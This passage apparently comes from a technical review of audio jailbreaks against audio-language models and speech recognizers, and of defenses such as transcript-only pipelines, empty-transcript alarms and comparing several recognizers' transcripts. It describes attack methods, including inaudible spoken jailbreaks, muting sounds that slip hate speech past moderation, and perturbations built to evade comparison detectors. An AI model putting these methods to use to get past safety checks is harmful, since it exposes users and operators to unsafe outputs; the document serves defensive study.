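*Sirens' Whisper* (2026) instead delivers spoken jailbreaks in near-ultrasonic sound that people can't hear. Its targets include text-only language models with voice input and two audio-language models. The attack poses the same problem for a transcript-only pipeline, although it doesn't transfer a perturbation between encoders. It reaches the language model more reliably when the recognizer transcribes the hidden speech more accurately.

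### An empty transcript

The 0.64-second sounds from *Muting Whisper* make Whisper return an empty transcript. In 2024, Raina and colleagues pointed out that these sounds could get hate speech past a moderation system that relies on transcripts. A transcript check has the same weakness if its filter approves empty text. An attacker could play the muting sound before a harmful request, and the audio-language model would receive both.

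That study did not test the sounds on an audio-language model. The sounds work by triggering the end-of-text marker in Whisper's decoder, so a model that uses only Whisper's encoder would probably still understand the speech that follows. The sounds might still disturb the encoder, though.

The attacker would need to know which recognizer the operator runs. Raina and colleagues tested the sound computed for Whisper tiny on the base, small and medium models, and the sound computed for medium on the three smaller models. In all six tests, the sounds silenced 0% of the recordings, and the transcripts kept their usual length.

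Computing one sound on several models at once helped only partly. In the best of three attempts with the English-only tiny, base and small models, the sound silenced tiny on 98.4% of recordings and base on 99.1%, but never silenced small. A sound computed on those three models plus medium silenced tiny and medium, but not base or small.

The researchers' explanation is that the end-of-text marker has no natural sound. The models all learned what "boy" sounds like from real speech, but each can have its own accidental sound for the marker. To test this, they compared how the marker's vector relates to those of ordinary words in different models. This relationship varied much more for the marker than for ordinary words between most English-only models. But it varied less for the marker between multilingual tiny and medium, and the sound still didn't transfer between them. The explanation is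 plausible, but their measure doesn't reliably predict transfer.

An empty transcript is a useful warning because clear speech almost never produces one by accident. Without the attack, the share of empty transcripts was 0.0% for all eight Whisper models on 2,939 audiobook recordings. Whisper's built-in check for recordings without speech also never returned "no speech" when the attack emptied the transcript. So if a speech detector finds a voice but the transcript is empty, the operator has good reason to withhold the audio and ask the user to repeat the request. Noisy calls would produce more false alarms than audiobooks, but repeating a sentence is a small inconvenience.

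The rule should also apply to recordings without a detectable voice. *AUDIOJAILBREAK* used music and sound effects as carriers, and an empty transcript of such audio may be correct. A voice assistant that answers only spoken requests can refuse to forward any audio without a transcript. A service that identifies music or other sounds can't do that and needs a different check.

Attackers may also shorten a transcript without emptying it. In the few cases where the muting sound failed to empty Whisper medium's transcript, the recordings were long, and the transcript shrank from about 43 words to 25. The audiobook speakers averaged about 2.8 words a second, so a loss of this size would reduce the transcript to roughly 1.6 words a second. An operator could flag transcripts that are too short for the amount of speech, but this would also flag slow speakers and recordings with long pauses.

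A sound placed before speech can also change the task the recognizer performs. Raina and Gales (2024), in *Controlling Whisper*, made Whisper medium translate foreign speech into English although it was set to transcribe. For French speech, their strongest sound lasted 5.12 seconds and had practically no amplitude limit. A language detector gave the output an average 98.2% probability of being English. With a sound of 0.64 seconds and a limit of 0.02, the average was 42.9%. Individual outputs were either almost entirely in English or not in English at all.

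A filter that searches for French phrases would miss a harmful request in such a transcript, though one that works in both languages might still catch it. The translations from French were about as good as those from Whisper's normal translation mode, but the German and Russian ones were clearly worse and could lose some of the meaning. An operator who knows which language the user speaks can treat an unexpected change of language as another warning.

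### Tests of the two uses

No published evaluation from 2026 appears to compare a transcript-only pipeline with a transcript check on the same perturbed recordings. The nearest result is in *AEGIS*, where Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026) tested several defenses on Qwen2-Audio, including one that first processed the recording with Whisper large-v3. They call this preprocessing, which suggests that the transcript replaced the audio, but they don't describe the setup further.

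| Benchmark | Unsafe replies without a defense | Unsafe replies with Whisper preprocessing |
|---|---|---|
| AJailBench, original set | 12.6% | 12.2% |
| JALMBench, two subsets | 16.7% | 31.1% |
| SACRED-Bench, dialogues with several speakers | 42.5% | 3.2% |

Preprocessing nearly eliminated the attacks that spread a harmful request over a conversation between several speakers, probably because they depend on how the model interprets the different voices, which a plain transcript doesn't preserve. But on JALMBench, unsafe replies nearly doubled. Clear text may have made some requests easier for Qwen2-Audio to understand and answer, or its safety training may work differently for text. The study doesn't report results for computed perturbations separately, so we can't tell from it how well a transcript protects against them.

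Liao and colleagues' defense, AEGIS, uses the model's internal state instead of a transcript. They found that the state of the middle layers often still differs between harmful and harmless inputs, even when the model goes on to comply with the harmful ones. AEGIS detects this difference and activates small added components that strengthen refusal. Even on types of attack left out of its training, it kept unsafe replies below 1% on all three benchmarks, but refusals of harmless requests rose by 5.3 percentage points. The spoken question in a WhisperInject recording is harmless, and Liao and colleagues didn't test whether the model's internal state would reveal the attack.

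Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, tested ten open models with VoiceShield, an input filter built on Whisper. The filter cut the average attack success rate from 24.5% to 16.5%, and its effect depended strongly on the attack. The rate fell from 17.6% to 0.4% for jailbreak prompts read aloud, but only from 45.8% to 44.1% for an attack that tries many accents, emotions and languages until one works. The filter also raised refusals of harmless requests from 17.1% to 30.7%. None of the attacks used computed perturbations, but the pattern suggests that this kind of filter works best when an attack can be recognized from its wording.

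A transcript-only pipeline keeps the perturbation from reaching the language model directly, but it also discards tone of voice and every sound that isn't speech. That loss may be small for many services. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared audio-language models with pipelines built around the same language models. Ultravox behaved almost exactly like its matching pipeline, while Qwen2-Audio differed more. The pipelines did better than the audio-language models when there was background noise. The study also found that the audio-language models retained information about how people spoke but failed to use it. A service that needs only the words therefore loses little by withholding the audio, but a transcript won't work for a service that has to recognize music or an alarm.

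## Comparing the transcripts of several recognizers

An operator can run several recognizers on the same recording and treat a large difference between their transcripts as a warning. This check relies on perturbations transferring poorly between recognizers. If a perturbation makes one recognizer output "open the front door" while the others still transcribe the question the person asked, the mismatch exposes the attack.

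### The multiversion detector

In *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples*, Zeng, Su and colleagues (2018) based their detector on multiversion programming, a software engineering practice in which developers write several versions of a program independently, so a flaw in one is unlikely to appear in the others. It protects DeepSpeech 0.1.0 by comparing its transcript with those of up to three other recognizers.

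The detector first converts each transcript into a code for its pronunciation, so that different spellings of similar sounds count as a match. It then uses the Jaro-Winkler measure to score how similar DeepSpeech's transcript is to each of the others, from 0 for very different strings to 1 for nearly identical ones. A trained classifier decides from these scores whether to raise an alarm. In one example, a person says "I wish you wouldn't" and DeepSpeech 0.1.0 transcribes it as "A sight for sore eyes". Google's and Amazon's services transcribe the spoken words correctly, and DeepSpeech 0.1.1 produces "I wish you live".

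The test used 2,400 ordinary audiobook recordings and 2,400 adversarial ones, all of which fooled DeepSpeech 0.1.0. Zeng and colleagues used Carlini and Wagner's method for 1,800 of the attacks and, for the other 600, a method that needs no access to the recognizer's weights but could hide only two words in a recording.

| Recognizers compared with DeepSpeech 0.1.0 | Attacks missed | False alarms |
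|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech 0.1.1 | 0.50% | 0.38% |
| Google Cloud Speech | 0.46% | 1.71% |
| Amazon Transcribe | 0.34% | 0.25% |
| All three | 0.21% | 0.04% |

Even a slightly newer version of the same recognizer was enough. Running it in parallel added only 0.065 seconds to an average recognition time of 8.8 seconds, although it still requires extra computation. But the second recognizer has to be accurate. With Kaldi, which made too many mistakes on ordinary speech, the detector's accuracy fell below 80%.

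At the time, nobody had a reliable way to make attacks that fooled several different recognizers, so Zeng and colleagues simulated the similarity scores such attacks would produce, without creating any audio. If an attack fooled both DeepSpeech and Google's service, the two transcripts would contain the same command and match as well as they do for ordinary speech. The researchers therefore drew the similarity score for that pair at random from the scores of ordinary recordings, and took the remaining scores from real attacks.

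A detector trained only on the real attacks flagged 99.83% of simulated attacks that fooled one of the three comparison recognizers, but only 30% to 65% of those that fooled two. Training on simulated attacks that fooled two recognizers cut the misses to about 2% but raised false alarms to 3.47%, probably because a single low score then had to be enough to trigger an alarm. The simulation leaves out attacks that partly work on a recognizer and produce intermediate scores. No version of the detector can catch an attack that makes all the recognizers write the same command, and the method also works less well when the command closely resembles the spoken words.

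Cheng, Sankar and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial command detection using parallel Speech Recognition systems*, tried a much simpler second recognizer. A small model can run on a home device, and its owner can retrain it often, so the attacker has no fixed model to study. The system rejects a command if the word error rate between the two transcripts exceeds a threshold. The system caught half of the attacks with no false alarms when it used the best of the four models tested as the second recognizer.

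That test had only 20 attacks, hidden in music, and 20 ordinary commands in a synthetic voice. Zero false alarms in 20 commands is consistent with an actual false-alarm rate as high as 14%. The recognizers were also inaccurate. On the ordinary commands, the main one got 39.7% of words wrong and the best of the second recognizers got 63.0% wrong, so they often disagreed without any attack.

### When the target writes no transcript

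Both detectors compare the attacked system's own transcript with those of other recognizers. An audio-language model writes a reply rather than a transcript, so an attack on it may leave every transcript intact. When the perturbation is added to a harmless spoken question, as in *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial*, accurate recognizers all transcribe that question and the comparison detects nothing. They also agree when the speaker makes a harmful request and the perturbation only keeps the model from refusing, though a text filter can catch that request.

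Recognizers that all resist the perturbation are therefore poor at detecting it, because their transcripts agree. A better pair might combine a recognizer related to the audio-language model, which is more likely to make errors, with one of a different design that stays accurate. For Qwen2-Audio, these could be Whisper large-v3 and wav2vec 2.0. Nobody appears to have tested such a pair on jailbreak audio.

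Word error rate counts edits, so two recognizers' transcripts of the same speech must differ by at least the difference between their error rates. When Xie and colleagues computed perturbations on wav2vec 2.0, that recognizer had an error rate of 21.4% and Whisper-small had 4.4%. Their transcripts therefore differed by at least 17 edits per 100 spoken words. The altered speech in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* gave error rates of 75.4% for Whisper-small and 39.8% for HuBERT, which implies at least 35 edits per 100 words. Disagreement between transcripts can thus reveal an attack even when it causes errors in both recognizers, unless they make the same errors.

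An operator could also ask the audio-language model for a transcript and compare it with a recognizer's. No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to test this as a detector, and it may well miss jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues' perturbation jailbroke Qwen2-Audio on most requests while barely changing the model's own transcripts. Gupta and colleagues note that a jailbreak can work even when its transcript looks unremarkable.

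*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a related check in which the model compares its reply with the user's original instruction. The check caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of ordinary requests. It missed almost all the attacks that made the model refuse a request or behave as if it couldn't hear the audio, because those replies still looked like responses to the user.

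Qwen2-Audio's internal state may be more informative than its words. In the AdvWave-P audit, Chen and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal vectors, and it separated clean from perturbed audio perfectly on 50 requests. The classifier detected the type of perturbation, not whether the jailbreak succeeded, so it might not recognize a different attack.

Developers do compare current recognizers for other purposes. *Sommelier* (2026) describes a system that prepares training data by having three recognizers vote on each word. The system accepts a word if at least two agree and otherwise uses Whisper's word. *MOVER* (2025) explains that this method, called ROVER, works because recognizers make different errors. Voting could also correct a transcript when an attack affects only one recognizer. In a transcript check, however, the perturbed audio would still reach the audio-language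 model, so the operator should record the disagreement before the vote removes it.

Comparing transcripts also can't detect an attack that works through tone of voice. *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports a pilot defense for Qwen2-Audio that combines a text check with checks for unusual intonation and risky replies. Removing the text check weakened the defense most, and removing the intonation check had the next largest effect. When attackers adapted to the defense, their success rate rose from low single-digit percentages to the low teens.

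### Accents, noise and names

Recognizers disagree about ordinary speech too. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven current recognizers on the same recordings, most of the English ones read by a single speaker. On 67 of 73 recordings from a quiet room, and all 17 with a fan running, every recognizer had a word error rate below 30%. On 13 of 16 whispered recordings, at least one recognizer exceeded that rate. An alarm set near this level would rarely interrupt someone speaking normally but could stop most whispered requests.

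Recognizers with similar accuracy on clear speech may still disagree on other audio. Zoom's recognizer and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe had error rates of 7.4% and 7.3% on quiet English, but 34.7% and 8.8% on whispered English. When several people were talking near a distant microphone, the eleven recognizers' error rates ranged from 38.7% to 94.9%.

Zeng and colleagues also tested their detector on 118 recordings with ordinary noise about four times as strong as the speech. It flagged more than 90% of them at a threshold that allowed 5% false alarms on clean speech. They counted these flags as successes against untargeted attacks, but the same flags would be false alarms for a user in a noisy room. Sounds without speech cause another problem because Whisper sometimes invents text for them, as *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) documents. A recognizer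 that correctly writes nothing would then disagree completely with Whisper.

Names are harder than other words for some recognizers. In Mansoor and colleagues' English recordings, Deepgram's recognizer correctly transcribed 81.4% of the words in names and 91.1% of other words. In *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026) studied thirteen men with non-standard British accents and found that errors made up about 10% of the transcribed text. Many errors involved verbs or names, and most sounded similar to the spoken words. Comparing transcripts by pronunciation, as Zeng and colleagues do, should therefore prevent some of these false alarms.

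Recognizers also differ in how they write the same words. Qwen3-ASR spelled out 68% of the numbers that the script gave as digits, such as "seven" for "7", while two AssemblyAI recognizers turned about 41% of number words into digits. For Urdu speech, some recognizers wrote mostly in the Hindi writing system, so two transcripts of the same words could have no letters in common. An operator has to standardize numbers and writing systems before comparing transcripts.

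Requiring recognizers to agree exactly would reject many correct transcripts. *Utterance-Level Methods for Identifying Reliable ASR-Output for Child Speech* (2026) compares an ordinary Whisper model with a version fine-tuned on children's speech. In English, the ordinary model's transcript matched the sentence the child was supposed to read for 70.6% of utterances, and both models' transcripts matched it for 55.9%. Requiring both to match therefore excluded about a fifth of the ordinary model's matching transcripts, and the reported error rates imply that over 90% of those excluded were correct. In Dutch, the same requirement also excluded about a fifth, but most of those were wrong, so the value of adding a second recognizer depends heavily on how accurate the first one is.

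Comparing transcripts also takes time, because the system has to wait for the slowest recognizer. In Mansoor and colleagues' tests, the median wait between the end of speech and the final text ranged from 313 to 760 milliseconds.

### The chance that both fail

An attack gets past a transcript check only if it succeeds on the audio-language model and the recognizer's transcript fails to stop it. The probability of both is

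$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(\text{model fails}) \times P(\text{recognizer fails} \mid \text{model fails})$$

The last term is the recognizer's failure rate on only the recordings that fool the audio-language model. Suppose, as an invented example, that an attack fools the model 80% of the time. If the recognizer fails on 5% of those recordings, both fail 0.80 × 0.05 = 4% of the time. If it fails on 70% of them, both fail 56% of the time. A recognizer is therefore much less useful when it fails on many of the recordings that fool the model.

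Multiplying the two systems' overall failure rates gives the rate at which both fail only if the failures are independent, and they can be related even when the systems share no weights. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of the attack recordings have faint perturbations, which fool the model 60% of the time and the recognizer 10% of the time. The other half have loud ones, which fool the model every time and the recognizer 90% of the time. Overall, the model fails on 80% of recordings and the recognizer on 50%, so multiplying gives 40%. But even if the failures are independent within each half, both systems fail on 6% of the faint recordings and 90% of the loud ones, or 48% overall.

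Real recognizers' errors are much more strongly related on difficult words. *Measuring the Verifier's Floor* (Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues, 2026) tested Whisper, wav2vec 2.0 and OWSM, an open recognizer in the style of Whisper, on human audiobook recordings. Of 380 very rare words, they missed 31.8%, 30.3% and 32.9%, respectively. If their failures were independent, about 3% of the words would be missed by all three. In the test, all three missed the same 21.6%, about seven times as many.

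The recognizers came from three families, but their failures were not independent. A filter that looks for a rare word, such as the name of a chemical, could therefore miss it in all three transcripts. However, the recordings contained no attacks, and some of the shared errors may come from unclear speech or unusual spellings.

The direct way to measure joint failure is to take recordings that jailbreak the audio-language model, transcribe them with the recognizer, and count how many transcripts pass the filter. When the carrier is harmless, even an accurate transcript counts as a failure, because the filter approves it. The recognizer's failure rate is then close to 100%, so an attack that succeeds on the model 80% of the time gets past both the filter and the model almost 80% of the time.

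### One perturbation for several models

An attacker who expects the transcripts to be compared can compute the perturbation against several models at once by combining their losses. *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization* notes that this favors features the models have in common. But each added model requires more computation, and the same small change to the sound has to fool that model too.

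Raina and colleagues computed a muting sound for a single model in 0.45 hours for Whisper tiny and up to 8.4 hours for Whisper medium, using one data-center graphics processor. When they trained one sound on the English-only tiny and base models together, it silenced tiny on 99.4% of recordings but never silenced base. When they started training from a sound that already worked on base, the result silenced only base. They suggest transcribing with several diverse models as a defense, but point out that the computation grows in proportion to the number of models and that few deployed systems use more than one.

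Extra computation helped little against the recognizers that Nafez and colleagues defended. Their attack on six versions of a surrogate needed about 12 times as much gradient computation as an attack on one, but it added only two or three percentage points to the word error rate. However, the six versions came from different stages of the same training process, so this doesn't show what an attacker could gain from models of different designs.

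*Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) reports a similar experiment on networks that remove noise from speech. The researchers used two versions of one network to compute perturbations that people could barely hear, then tested them on a third. Its output got somewhat worse but remained intelligible. The attack worked better when the recording already had background noise or echo, which suggests that tests on clean speech may underestimate the risk.

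Other attacks have done much better. Fang and colleagues used four recognizers to compute songs with hidden commands, and these worked on many other recognizers, including Whisper. This weakens Cheng and colleagues' assumption that an attacker can't make two different recognizers write the same command. But a comparison would miss only the recordings that fooled all of its recognizers at once, and the totals don't show how often that happened, because a different recording of the same command may have worked on each recognizer.

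A jailbreak can pass the comparison if all the recognizers still transcribe the spoken words, which they do unless the perturbation disturbs them. The attacker therefore only has to limit how much the perturbation disturbs the more sensitive recognizers, which should be easier than making them all write the same false command. No one appears to have published a jailbreak computed under this constraint, so it is unknown how much the constraint would reduce the attack's success on the audio-language model.
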